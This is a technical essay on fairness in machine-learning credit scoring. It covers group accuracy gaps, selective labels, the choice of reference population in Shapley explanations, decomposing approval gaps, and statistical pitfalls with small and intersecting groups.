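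The rest of the gap was concentrated among applicants with clean files, meaning no past default. Among them, low-income and minority applicants were more likely than others to default later, but Blattner and Nelson found no such difference among people who had defaulted before. If that pattern is right, a past default separates risky borrowers from safe ones less sharply in the disadvantaged groups, which would be a real difference in how a feature predicts repayment. Blattner and Nelson call this evidence suggestive. Their preferred explanation is that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings, so a first default depends more on events that can't be predicted from a credit file. They also considered whether these groups borrow more from lenders that don't report missed payments to the main bureaus, but adding payday-loan records from another bureau, FactorTrust, did not narrow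 the gap.

### A better model or better data

If aggregation bias caused the accuracy gap, a model trained only on minority applicants should predict their defaults better than a model trained on everyone. If the majority's greater weight in the training objective caused it, weighting both groups equally should narrow it. Blattner and Nelson tested both ideas on 364,979 mortgage applicants, of whom 22.9% belonged to a minority and 28.3% had low incomes. They trained boosted trees and random forests on 219 variables from the credit files, and a logistic regression on 35 of those variables. A random forest averages the predictions of many separately grown trees.

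Neither change meaningfully reduced the gap with any of the three methods. Blattner and Nelson also compared the SHAP values of the models they had trained separately for each group. The models relied on similar features, which moved predictions in similar directions and by similar amounts. The coefficients of the separate logistic regressions were similar too, so the features mostly acted the same way across groups.

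A null result could also mean that the pooled models were already inferring group membership and adjusting for it. Blattner and Nelson think this unlikely. If so, the machine-learning models, which predicted minority status better than logistic regression did, should have had smaller accuracy gaps, and logistic regression should have gained more from separate training. They found neither.

The test has limits that matter for lenders elsewhere. Blattner and Nelson put all racial and ethnic minorities into one category, so opposite patterns within it could cancel out, as they do in a global explanation. More than 90% of the applicants already had another loan or card, so few had no credit record. And AUC depends only on how a model ranks people within a group, so overstating every minority applicant's risk by the same amount would not change it. The results are good evidence that separate models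 would not have made scores much more informative for minority mortgage applicants as a whole. They are much weaker evidence about recent immigrants or other narrower groups a lender might define.

### Whose repayment the lender has seen

Repayment records exist only for applicants who received a loan. Past approvals therefore determine which cases a model can learn from, and lenders may have applied different standards to different groups when approving them.

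Suppose half of a bank's thin-file applicants have an employer who will vouch for them, and 4% of this half would default on a loan. Of the other half, 12% would default. A loan officer phones the employers and approves only the first half, but nobody records the calls. Applicants with thick files get loans without a call, and 6% of them default. A model trained on these loans will associate a thin file with lower risk, because 4% of thin-file borrowers defaulted, compared with 6% of the others. But if the bank had lent to every thin-file applicant, 8% would have defaulted. If the bank replaces the officer with the model, it will approve many people the officer would have refused, and its losses will rise.

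Dropping refused applicants from the data leaves this problem in place, and including their files does not supply the missing outcomes. Modellers call the attempt to estimate those outcomes reject inference. Blattner and Nelson did this by checking whether refused applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another debt (a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan) within two years of applying for a mortgage. This measure was closely related to mortgage default among people who did get a mortgage, but it is still a substitute. Their measure of refusal is also a substitute, because they counted someone as refused if a lender's credit check led to no new mortgage in the following three quarters, which would include a person who changed her mind about moving.

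Blattner and Nelson also looked for borrowers whom banks had only just approved. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages American banks to lend in poorer areas, and regulators periodically examine their compliance. Banks make more loans in eligible areas shortly before an examination, so the extra borrowers are people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If an examination leads to ten more loans and three more defaults, the marginal default rate is 30%. The estimated marginal default rates for refinancing loans were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. These similar rates suggest that banks did not require minority applicants to have a lower risk of default.

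With these estimates they built a model of a lender that combines a credit score with other information, and used it to estimate what would happen if scores were equally precise for every group. About 35% of minority applicants obtained loans, compared with more than half of non-minority applicants. In the model, equal precision raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase came from approving people the lender would have accepted before if it had known their true risk.

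Low-income applicants gained only 0.8 points, although about 35% of them had obtained loans too. More precise scores reveal hidden good risks, but also bad risks whom the lender had been approving by mistake. So better data would close about half of the approval gap for minority applicants and very little of the gap for low-income applicants. The low-income estimate is also less certain, because the examinations had a statistically weaker effect on lending to that group. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions, including perfect competition between lenders and normally distributed risk.

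Blattner and Nelson warn that imprecise scores may perpetuate themselves, because people who are refused loans for having thin credit files cannot add repaid loans to those files. A better algorithm could not break this cycle if the information it needs was never created.

### Fitting repayment better or inferring group membership

A more flexible model can change how groups fare even if each feature has the same relationship to repayment in every group. In *Predictably unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared a traditional model of mortgage default with a machine-learning one. The machine-learning model estimated a lower risk of default than the traditional model for about 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but for only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

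Fuster and colleagues gave the details in a 2020 presentation. They linked application records, which include race, to the later performance of 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They counted a borrower as defaulting if she fell at least 90 days behind within three years. The traditional model was a logistic regression that divided credit score, income and the ratio of the loan to the home's value into ranges, much like a scorecard. The new model was a random forest. Neither model used race. The random forest raised the AUC only from 0.857 to 0.863, but its predictions were more spread out around the same average, so it rated some borrowers safer and others riskier than the traditional model did.

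Fuster and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this can favour one group. The random forest may fit the relationship between features and default more closely, which they call flexibility, or it may use combinations of features to guess the borrower's race, which they call triangulation. An invented example with one feature shows the difference. Suppose 20% of borrowers belong to a minority, and half of the minority have an unusually high or low value of the feature, compared with 10% of the majority. There is no straight-line trend between the feature and default, so a straight-line model predicts a default rate of 2.7% for everyone.

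- Flexibility: borrowers with unusual values default at 6% and all others at 2%, whatever their group. A flexible model discovers this. Half of the minority now look riskier than before, but only a tenth of the majority do.
- Triangulation: the feature has no bearing on default, but minority borrowers default at 4% and majority borrowers at 2.4%. A flexible model notices that people with unusual values default more often, because more than half of them belong to the minority. It predicts 3.3% for unusual values and 2.6% for the rest, so a majority borrower with an unusual value looks riskier because of whom she resembles.

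To find out which mattered more, Fuster and colleagues gave the models race as an input. If inferring race were the main source of the random forest's advantage, adding race to the traditional model should have produced much of the same improvement. It raised the AUC only from 0.8569 to 0.8573, while the random forest reached 0.8634 without race and 0.8641 with it. Race therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the combined gain from adding race and switching to the random forest, whichever change came first. On three other measures of accuracy, its share ranged from 2% to 23%.

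The random forest was slightly better than the traditional model at identifying Black and Hispanic borrowers from their other characteristics, with an AUC of 0.753 against 0.749. Both models could therefore have inferred a good deal about race, but inferring it added little to their accuracy. But these measures average over all borrowers, so inferred race could affect the predictions for a small group without changing the averages much.

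The result is stronger evidence that outcomes differ between groups than that features relate to default differently in each group. In a pure case of flexibility, the same curve relates each feature to default for everybody, and groups fare differently because their members are at different points on it. Fuster and colleagues also observed repayment only on loans that lenders had made, so their data have the same problem as the data from the bank with the unrecorded telephone calls.

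Changes in predicted risk affected interest rates as well as approvals. Fuster and colleagues simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates using each model's predictions. Under the random forest, approval rates rose slightly in every racial group, including from 77.7% to 79.3% for Black borrowers. But the average interest rate for Black borrowers went from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points above the market average, while the average for White non-Hispanic borrowers fell slightly relative to the market. The spread of interest rates within each group also increased, most of all among Black borrowers.

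### Approval gaps in microfinance and digital lending

Comparing groups by one characteristic at a time can miss a gap. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and half of each group has children. It approves 80% of men with children and 40% of women with children, but 40% of childless men and 80% of childless women. Men, women, parents and people without children each have an approval rate of 60%. Comparing approval rates by sex and then by parenthood would show no gap, although mothers are approved half as often as fathers.

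Kim, Lessmann and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Models in Credit*, looked for such patterns in more than 100,000 unsecured loans from a Spanish microlending platform. The data included conventional credit records, bank transactions and details of the device each applicant used. Kim and colleagues examined gender, age, marital status, single parenthood and number of children, and found that a model could appear fair overall while disparities grew as they combined more of these characteristics. Single parenthood and number of children also mattered, although lending law does not always treat them as protected characteristics.

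These findings concern who gets credit. A single parent might fare worse because the model treats her income differently, or because it treats everyone's income alike and hers is lower. Combining more traits also leaves fewer people in each group. Two sexes, four age bands, three marital statuses and four family sizes make 96 groups, so 100,000 loans would average about a thousand per group, with far fewer in some. Chance alone will then produce some large gaps between groups.

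The most recent of these comparisons comes from Southern Europe. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. It compared several models on accuracy and on how they treated a subgroup marginalised by ethnicity and economic position. One measure is the subgroup's approval rate divided by that of other applicants, so 1 means equal rates.

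| Model | AUC | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |

The more flexible model was more accurate but widened the disparity. Fuster and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in American mortgages. Neither model used sensitive characteristics as inputs. Among applicants who would have repaid, members of the subgroup were 16.5 percentage points less likely than others to get a loan, even under logistic regression.

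The logistic regression also shows why such gaps are poor evidence that features act differently across groups. It produced a ratio of 0.67 even though, without hand-built interactions, it gives each feature the same weight for everyone. The neural network's lower ratio might come from interactions that work against the subgroup or from curved effects that are the same for all applicants, and approval rates are not enough to tell which.

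Alcarva also found that changes in training could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. Blattner and Nelson found that changing the weights of past cases barely helped, but they were trying to make predictions for the minority more accurate, so they gave the groups equal influence. Standard reweighing instead weights past cases so that group membership and repayment are unrelated in the training data, which brings approval rates closer together. A lender can therefore narrow an approval gap considerably while its scores remain just as noisy for the people it newly approves.

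## Building explanations for groups chosen in advance

Approval rates cannot show whether a model counts a feature differently for two groups. For that, an analyst has to look at how the features produced the scores, and a subgroup explanation summarises this for one part of the applicant population. When a lender names the groups in advance, the procedure is usually as follows:

1. Choose the groups, such as applicants who are new to credit and applicants with established files.
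2. Find out or estimate which group each applicant belongs to.
3. Choose the reference population with which to compare them.
4. Compute each applicant's attributions.
5. Average the attributions within each group, keeping their plus and minus signs.
6. Estimate how far chance could have moved each average.
7. Compare the groups.

The third step causes the most trouble. A poorly chosen reference population can hide a difference in how the model treats groups, or create the appearance of one that doesn't exist.

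### Estimating who belongs to a group

A credit file shows whether an applicant is new to credit, but American credit files do not contain race, so analysts often estimate it from names and addresses, as Blattner and Nelson did. The usual calculation starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each group and adjusts it for where she lives. Suppose 30% of people with her surname belong to a minority, and minority members are four times as likely as others to live in her neighbourhood. The odds that she belongs to the minority are 0.3/0.7 × 4, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. An analyst who assigns everyone above 50% to the minority will misclassify 37% of applicants like her.

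Such errors can make a difference between groups look smaller or larger. Suppose the minority makes up 20% of applicants, and the average attribution for income is −8 points for its members and 0 for everyone else. The estimate identifies half of the minority and counts the other half as majority. If the missing half is typical, the "majority" now averages −0.9 points, and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 7.1. But an estimate based on addresses mostly identifies people in largely minority neighbourhoods, who may be poorer. If their average is −12 and the missing half's is −4, the measured gap is 11.6 points. More data would not correct either figure.

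Blattner and Nelson found that models trained separately on minority and non-minority applicants used features in similar ways. Misclassification could also have contributed to this similarity, because putting some people in the wrong group mixes the two training samples.

### Choosing the reference population

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes Shapley values as explaining why an applicant got a particular score rather than the average one. The explanation depends on which population the average comes from. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that analysts should choose this reference population to fit the question they want to answer.

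The earlier example of new accounts shows how much depends on this. Applicants with established files, who make up 90% of the total, score 640, 630 or 620 with zero, one or two new accounts. Applicants new to credit score 620, 630 or 640. Now suppose that the type of file is also an input to the model, and consider an applicant who is new to credit and has opened two accounts. She scores 640, which is 10 points above the average of all applicants. Her attributions against this pooled population come from the two orders in which the features can enter:

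- Accounts first: giving everyone two accounts changes the average from 630 to 0.9 × 620 + 0.1 × 640 = 622, a loss of 8. Making everyone new to credit then raises it to 640, a gain of 18.
- File type first: making everyone new to credit leaves the average at 630, a change of 0. Giving everyone two accounts then raises it to 640, a gain of 10.

The attribution for accounts is (−8 + 10)/2 = +1, and the attribution for file type is (18 + 0)/2 = +9.

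If the reference population contains only people who are new to credit, file type cannot explain any of the difference, because they all have the same file type as she does. Their average is also 630, so her new accounts get the full +10. Both sets of attributions are correct Shapley values for the same score. But a reader who saw only the first set would think that her new accounts hardly mattered, although each one raised her score by 10 points.

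A result from Merrick and Taly explains where the +1 comes from. When the analyst draws missing features from the whole reference population, an attribution is the average of the attributions from comparing the applicant with each member of that population separately. Compared with any established applicant, her accounts get exactly 0, because extra accounts count against her in one order and equally in her favour in the other. Compared with applicants new to credit, they get +10 on average. If $m$ is the share of the reference population that is new to credit, the attribution is therefore

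$$(1-m)\times 0 + m \times 10 = 10m .$$

The smaller her group, the less her accounts appear to matter. If only 1% of applicants were new to credit, the attribution would be 0.1 points. The table compares her with an established applicant who also has two new accounts and scores 620:

| Reference population | New to credit: accounts | New to credit: file type | Established: accounts | Established: file type |
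|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | +1 | +9 | −9 | −1 |
| New to credit only | +10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Established only | 0 | +10 | −10 | 0 |

The +9 for file type depends on both groups having the same average score. If everyone new to credit scored 30 points lower, her file type would get −18, but her accounts would still get +1.

Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, found similar shifts in credit data. They trained boosted trees on ten features to predict serious arrears and explained one borrower's score against all borrowers, against those who had repaid and against those who had defaulted. Monthly income was the most important feature in the first two explanations. In the third, income mattered less than utilisation and the number of payments more than 90 days late, and the attribution for utilisation changed sign. The borrower had defaulted,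 and Woźnica and colleagues consider other defaulters a better reference population for this case than all borrowers. A lender faces a similar choice when giving reasons for a refusal.

The choice of reference data also lets a lender manipulate the explanation. Woźnica and colleagues altered the reference data for a heart disease model so slightly that the distribution of each feature looked almost unchanged. A partial dependence curve that had risen steadily then showed no clear trend. An auditor therefore needs to know which records the lender used, and should ideally choose them herself.

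Some auditors use the advantaged group as the reference. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does this to test whether a decision would change if the candidate were treated as a member of that group. Changing an input that a model ignores never changes the score, so the paper is wrong to argue that comparison with the population average can register bias in a decision that used no protected information. Using the advantaged group also has a drawback, shown in the last row of the table. If established applicants are the reference, the new-to-credit applicant's accounts get an attribution of zero.

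The explanation also depends on how the analyst draws the missing features. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose model hires every man and no women, ignoring whether applicants can lift heavy loads. 90% of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. A man who lifts well gets a recommendation of 1, compared with an average of 0.9. If the analyst draws missing features from the whole population, the explanation attributes the full 0.1 difference to his being male. If she draws them only from people who share his known features, then knowing that he lifts well implies that he is a man, and the explanation attributes 0.05 to each feature. In lending, this second method can credit part of a group difference to a proxy that the model does not use.

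### When one rule looks like two

A reference population can also create a difference. Suppose a model deducts 10 points for each new account from everybody, and an analyst explains each applicant by comparison with her own group. With $\bar a$ for the average number of new accounts in the group, an applicant with two accounts gets

$$-10 \times (2 - \bar a).$$

Having two new accounts contributes −10 points in a group that averages one and 0 points in a group that averages two. A report might then state that two new accounts lower applicants' scores by 10 points in the first group and not at all in the second, although the same rule applies to both.

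Comparing everyone with the same population removes this error. With a reference average of one account, anyone with two accounts gets an attribution of −10. The attributions then average 0 in the first group and −10 in the second, because people in the second group have opened more accounts. This difference correctly shows that new accounts lower the second group's scores relative to the first's, but it does not show that the model weights an account differently for the two groups.

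To check whether the model does that, an analyst can look at how the attribution changes with the feature. In the one-rule example, going from zero accounts to two changes the attribution by −20 points in both groups, even if each group is its own reference, because the group's average cancels out. In the earlier example with opposite effects, the change is −20 for established applicants and +20 for those new to credit. Averaging all the attributions in each group would miss this difference, because they run from +10 to −10 in one group and from −10 to +10 in the other, so both averages are zero. The analyst should therefore average the signed attributions at each value of the feature, or plot the attributions against the feature.

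Suppose an analyst computes attributions exactly and draws missing features from the whole population for both groups. It follows from Bordt and von Luxburg's result that an additive model must then give two applicants with the same number of accounts the same attribution for them. If the attributions differ, the model must contain an interaction. The size of the difference is a poor measure of the size of the interaction. In the first row of the table, the attributions for two accounts differ by 10 points between the groups, while the true difference is 20.

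Neither comparison shows that the interaction is with group membership itself. As in the earlier boosted-tree example, the penalty may depend on the length of the credit record, and one group may have more short records. To rule that out, the analyst has to compare people from different groups whose files are otherwise alike.

### The common-baseline principle

According to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), a model can give groups equal rates of favourable outcomes and still treat them differently. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) look for such cases by matching each person with someone from the other group who had the same actual outcome and the most similar financial features, then comparing the matched people's attributions. Both are real people from the data, so the method avoids inventing an applicant with an unlikely combination of race and neighbourhood.

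The attributions come from integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other models with smooth scores. It starts from a baseline record $b$, changes it in a straight line into the applicant's record $x$, and adds up each feature's effect on the score $f$ along the way:

$$A_j = (x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 f'_j\big((1-t)\,b+t\,x\big)\,dt .$$

Here $A_j$ is the attribution for feature $j$, and $f'_j$ is the slope of the score in that feature.

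Popoola and Sheppard's common-baseline principle requires both people in a pair to have the same baseline. In their example, one applicant earns $60,000 and belongs to a group that averages $50,000. Her match earns $62,000 and belongs to a group that averages $55,000. If the model gives everyone one point per $1,000 of income, separate baselines produce attributions of 10 and 7, so the person with the higher income gets the lower attribution. With the first group's average as the baseline for both, the attributions are 10 and 12, and the difference of 2 matches the $2,000 difference in income.

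Popoola and Sheppard compare two people on all features by scaling each person's list of attributions to length one, measuring the distance between the lists and halving it. The result is 0 if the attributions are in the same proportions and 1 if they are exactly opposed. They then train neural networks to jointly minimise prediction errors, differences in error rates between groups, and the squares of these distances.

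The tests used simulated data, 1,000 German credit records, US census records with income above $50,000 as the outcome, and US mortgage data from 2024. The protected characteristic was race in the mortgage data and sex in the German and census data. The datasets recorded it, so it didn't need to be estimated. The last two columns of the table show the share of people whose decision matched their counterpart's but whose attributions did not.

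| Data | Distance, ordinary network | Distance, new training | Same decision, different attributions: ordinary | Same decision, different attributions: new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.29 | 0.28 | 39% | 30% |
| German credit | 0.56 | 0.21 | 68% | 17% |
| Census income | 0.48 | 0.08 | 68% | 1% |
| US mortgages | 0.36 | 0.16 | 51% | 1% |

Popoola and Sheppard's discussion gives the final distance for mortgages as 0.26 rather than 0.16. On the German data, three standard methods for making outcomes fairer raised the share with different attributions to about 90%, which supports the claim that equalising outcomes does not make a model reach them in the same way.

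The distances are weaker evidence that the models treated groups differently. A common baseline removes the error from group averages, but the matched people still have different files. Suppose a rule gives every applicant one point per $1,000 of income and deducts 10 points per new account, and the baseline is $50,000 and one new account. An applicant with $60,000 and one new account gets attributions of +10 and 0. Her match, with $62,000 and two new accounts, gets +12 and −10. The distance between them is 0.34, close to the average for the ordinary mortgage network, even though the same rule scored both applicants.

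The simulated data support the same conclusion. Popoola and Sheppard generated the outcomes from financial features alone, using the same rule for both groups, and the ordinary network learned that rule almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.992. Yet 39% of people still fell into the category "same decision, different attributions". Imperfect matches probably account for much of that. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can add to the distance, but they do not state how large the distance must be to count as different reasoning.

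A network can also reduce the distances by becoming less useful. When Popoola and Sheppard trained one on the German data for accuracy and similar attributions only, the gap in error rates fell to zero, which they take as a sign that consistent reasoning promotes equal outcomes. The network's F1 score, which combines the share of approved people who were good risks with the share of good risks it approved, was 0.8235. In that dataset 70% of people are good risks, so a model that approved everybody would have no gap in error rates and an F1 score of

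$$\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} = 0.8235 .$$

The network may have just approved everyone. The version trained for all three goals did somewhat better, with an F1 score of 0.8352, so it was not just approving everyone. But a lender using this kind of training would need to check that the model still distinguished good risks from bad ones.

### Dividing a gap among the features

Attributions can also show which features a gap between groups comes from. Each applicant's attributions add up to the difference between her score and the reference average. If everyone has the same reference population, that average cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's mean score from another's:

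$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = \sum_j \big(\bar\phi_{j,A} - \bar\phi_{j,B}\big),$$

where $\bar\phi_{j,A}$ is the mean attribution for feature $j$ in group A. For a gap in approval rates, the analyst explains the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If group A's approval rate is 15 percentage points below group B's, the decomposition might assign −9 points to utilisation, −8 to late payments and +2 to new accounts.

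A cut-off makes decisions non-additive even when the scores are additive, because a ten-point difference in score changes the outcome only for applicants near the cut-off. Two people with the same utilisation can therefore get different attributions for approval under an ordinary scorecard. An analyst who wants to detect interactions in the scoring rule should explain scores rather than decisions.

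*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, applies the decomposition to 10,000 simulated loan applicants. Men and women in the simulation are equally likely to default, and the model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. When the simulation lowers women's reported incomes by random amounts of up to $30,000, their average predicted risk rises, and the decomposition correctly assigns the gap to income. The decomposition would look the same if women really earned less. Each tree in this model makes only one split, so the model has no interactions between features. It therefore counts each feature the same way for men and women, and every gap comes from differences in their data.

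The decomposition can also reveal effects that cancel out. In another simulation, the records omit part of women's job history, which raises their predicted risk, and some of their defaults, which lowers it. The model learns the effect of the missing defaults through a shopping score that is correlated with sex. The overall gap is close to zero, but the decomposition shows the opposing contributions of job history and the shopping score. When the tutorial adds sex as an input for diagnosis, the shopping score's contribution moves to sex and job history's does not change. This suggests that the shopping score was acting as a proxy for sex, while the problem with job history was in the feature itself.

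Opposite effects within each group are harder to find. In the new-accounts example, the decomposition would show no gap for any feature, because every mean attribution is zero in both groups.

A feature's share of a gap also does not measure its causal effect. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) trained boosted trees to predict refusals in US mortgage data, with race among the inputs, and SHAP attributed 0.8 percentage points to race. A causal analysis of the same data estimated a direct effect of at least 1.9 points and another 6.1 points through features such as credit score and the ratio of debt to income. SHAP attributes any effect of race that passes through those features to the features themselves. The causal estimates also depend on assumptions, above all that no unrecorded factor affects both the features and the refusals. Because the trees were trained on the decisions of many lenders,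 neither analysis describes a particular lender's scoring model.

### Testing the size of each contribution

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add significance tests to this kind of decomposition. Their method uses Shapley values twice. In the first stage, the players are groups rather than features, and the winnings are a measure of the model's behaviour, such as its approval rate, divided by the rate of a random classifier. With two groups and $v$ for this ratio, the first group's Shapley value is

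$$\varphi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) + v(1) - v(2)\big].$$

Subtracting the second group's value from the first's leaves $v(1) - v(2)$, so with two groups the first stage only reproduces the difference in rates. The second stage is more informative because it divides each group's value among the features and tests whether a feature contributes equally to both groups.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied this to census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. They measured how often it correctly identified those who did. Their results imply a rate of about 84% for men and 60% for women. Converted into percentage points, the contributions to this gap are:

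| Feature | Contribution to the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +21.5 | 18.3 to 24.7 |
| Hours worked per week | +14.1 | 10.9 to 17.2 |
| Years of education | +3.4 | −1.8 to 8.5 |
| Marital status | −14.8 | −22.0 to −7.6 |
| Total | 24.1 | 20.4 to 27.9 |

Marital status helped the model identify high-earning women more than it helped with high-earning men, so it narrowed the gap. The interval for education includes zero, so education's contribution could be due to chance. In lending, the same calculation could explain why a model approves a smaller share of creditworthy applicants in one group than in another.

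A model can pass the first-stage test and still fail the second, because features' contributions to the gap can have opposite signs and cancel out. But after Amri-Jouidel and colleagues corrected the model's decisions with a standard fairness method, neither the gap nor any feature's contribution to it was statistically significant.

The sizes of the contributions depend on the formula used to divide the gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also tried four alternatives to the Shapley value, and counted a feature as a source of unfairness if at least three of the five formulas found a significant difference. Under one alternative, the Equal Surplus value, age contributed about 41 points, compared with 21.5 under the Shapley value. The five formulas are not fully independent, since another of them is the average of the Shapley and Equal Surplus values. A lender could be fairly confident that age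 widened this gap, but not about by how much.

### Rules for groups that the user chooses

Rules can describe a group's treatment without any attributions. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, introduced MUSE, which imitates a model with two levels of if-then rules. The outer level defines a subgroup, and the inner level describes the model's decisions within it. A user can name the features that should define the subgroups. If a lender approves scores of 625 or more in the new-accounts example, and its analyst asks for subgroups by type of file, two rules reproduce every decision:

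- If the file is established, refuse applicants with two new accounts and approve the rest.
- If the applicant is new to credit, refuse those with no new accounts and approve the rest.

To build such a list, MUSE first collects conditions that hold for enough people in the data. It then searches for a way to combine them into a short list of rules that often agrees with the model, covers most people and rarely applies two rules to the same person. Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed at most 20 rules and five subgroups in their experiments.

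MUSE was tested on models of bail decisions, school graduation and depression. For a neural network that predicted depression, MUSE's rules agreed with about 80% of the network's decisions using an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to reach the same level of agreement. But rules with 80% overall agreement could still disagree with the network about every member of a group that makes up a fifth of the population.

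In a user study, people used the rules to answer questions about the network. Those with standard MUSE rules got 94.5% right and took 160 seconds per question. Eleven people whose rules used subgroups suited to each question got 98.3% right and took 78 seconds per question. Lakkaraju and colleagues marked the answers against the rules rather than against the network, so the study shows that people could read the rules, but not whether they understood the network correctly.

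Two sets of rules can also be hard to compare. *Incremental XAI* (2024) points out that MUSE may use different features in different subgroups. If the rules for one group mention utilisation and those for another mention late payments, the model may still use both features in both groups, and the search may have picked whichever gave the shorter rule. Very small groups may get no rules, because Lakkaraju and colleagues considered only conditions that held for at least 1% of the data.

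### Small and intersecting groups

Averages for small groups are also less certain. If attributions have a standard deviation of $s$ within a group of $n$ people, the 95% margin of error for their mean is about $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is 0.2 points for a group of 10,000 and 2.8 points for a group of 50, so a two-point difference between these groups could easily be due to chance. In the census data, the test sample contained 2,862 high-income men but only 501 high-income women, which made the variance of the women's rate 5.7 times as large as the men's.

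This margin covers only the randomness in choosing which people to explain. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists three other sources of randomness: training the model, sampling the reference population, and sampling the combinations of features when there are too many to compute. For example, the SHAP tutorial uses 100 randomly chosen applicants as the reference population for everyone. Suppose a model deducts 10 points per new account, and equal numbers of applicants have zero, one or two new accounts. The average number of new accounts in a sample of 100 has a margin of error of 0.16, so every attribution for new accounts could be off by about 1.6 points.

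If all groups share the same reference sample, the error from sampling is the same for everyone and cancels when the analyst compares groups. If each group has its own reference sample of 100, the errors are independent, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 2.3 points, no matter how many applicants the analyst explains. Merrick and Taly show how to compute confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from sampling the reference population.

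With large groups, the opposite mistake is more likely, because even tiny differences become statistically significant. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) compared the SHAP values of men and women in a model of credit default. The largest difference was for age, with a t-statistic of −6.98, meaning it was about seven times its standard error. But a difference of only one point would give a t-statistic of about 7 if there were 10,000 men, 10,000 women and a standard deviation of 10 points, so a lender needs the difference in points to judge whether it matters. The difference in SHAP values for age could also arise because the men and women in the data have different ages.

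Intersecting groups, such as single mothers under 30, are smaller still, and they multiply the number of comparisons. With 15 features, the 96 combinations of sex, age, marital status and family size mentioned earlier give 1,440 averages to compare with the rest of the population. At the usual 5% threshold, about 72 would appear significant even if the model treated everyone alike. Fixing a short list of groups and features before looking at the results reduces false alarms, and a stricter threshold reduces them further. Algorithms that search for groups make many more comparisons, so they need stronger safeguards.

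Some groups are too small for any of this to work quickly. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a lender needs about 384 members of the group to get the margin of error down to one point. If the group makes up 0.5% of 20,000 applicants a year, that takes almost four years, and by then the lender may have replaced the model.

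## Finding the groups that a model treats differently

A lender that names its groups in advance can only find differences between those groups. If a model penalises new accounts more heavily for people without a mortgage, comparing men with women may not reveal it. Several methods search for the groups instead. Some cluster applicants whose scores have similar explanations, while others search combinations of protected characteristics or split the population where a feature's effect changes. These methods can return very different groups for the same model because each has its own test for whether the model treats two people alike.

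### Clustering applicants by their attributions

The tool that Chan and colleagues built with credit modellers is called SUBPLEX. Its developers worked at New York University, Capital One and the University of São Paulo. The input is every applicant's attributions, so with 37 features each applicant is a list of 37 numbers. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compress the lists with principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with a few weighted sums that keep most of the variation.
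2. Group the applicants with k-means clustering. This starts from $k$ centres, assigns each applicant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Draw the applicants as points on a flat map, with similar attributions close together.
4. Show each feature's average attribution in each cluster.
5. Let an analyst merge, split or remove clusters by selecting points on the map.

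The output is a list of the applicants in each cluster, with the features that mattered most to their scores.

Chan and colleagues tested the compression step on 10,000 simulated points. As in the earlier two-feature test, feature A predicted the outcome in one half and feature B in the other. They trained a random forest, explained its predictions with LIME, and added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random numbers to the attributions. K-means became much worse at recovering the two halves without compression, but with it the clusters stayed accurate and took far less time to compute. The test was otherwise easy, because the halves were the same size and relied on different features, and they set k-means to find two groups.

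The credit example used 6,600 applicants from the FICO home-credit data and a neural network with 37 features. A modeller found five rationales, each dominated by different features:

- recent credit inquiries and accounts that had once been seriously late
- the average age of the applicant's accounts
- a risk estimate from an outside source
- an entry of "unknown delinquency" for the past 12 months, which Chan and colleagues interpret as having no record of late payment
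- an entry of "30 days delinquent" for the same period

Another cluster had no large attributions, and the modeller removed it as noise. (Chan and colleagues count five clusters before the removal and five rationales after it, so one of the counts must be wrong.) Removing the cluster makes the results clearer, but it also drops the applicants whose scores the explanation method could not explain. A lender looking for people its model handles badly might start with those applicants.

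All the features that Chan and colleagues name describe credit history, so the tool showed different rationales for customers with different credit histories. It did not test for differences between demographic groups, although the modellers said their ideal model would use different features for customers with different demographics.

The clusters are also weak evidence that the model has different rules for different people. The earlier model scores everyone as $700 - 10a - 2u$, where $a$ is the number of new accounts and $u$ is utilisation, with reference averages of 2 and 30. Applicants with six new accounts and average utilisation get attributions of −40 for new accounts and 0 for utilisation. Applicants with two new accounts and 50% utilisation get 0 and −40. K-means would separate the two groups perfectly, so an analyst could report two rationales for a model with a single formula.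 Something similar may have happened in the credit example, where the last two rationales come from different entries in the same field.

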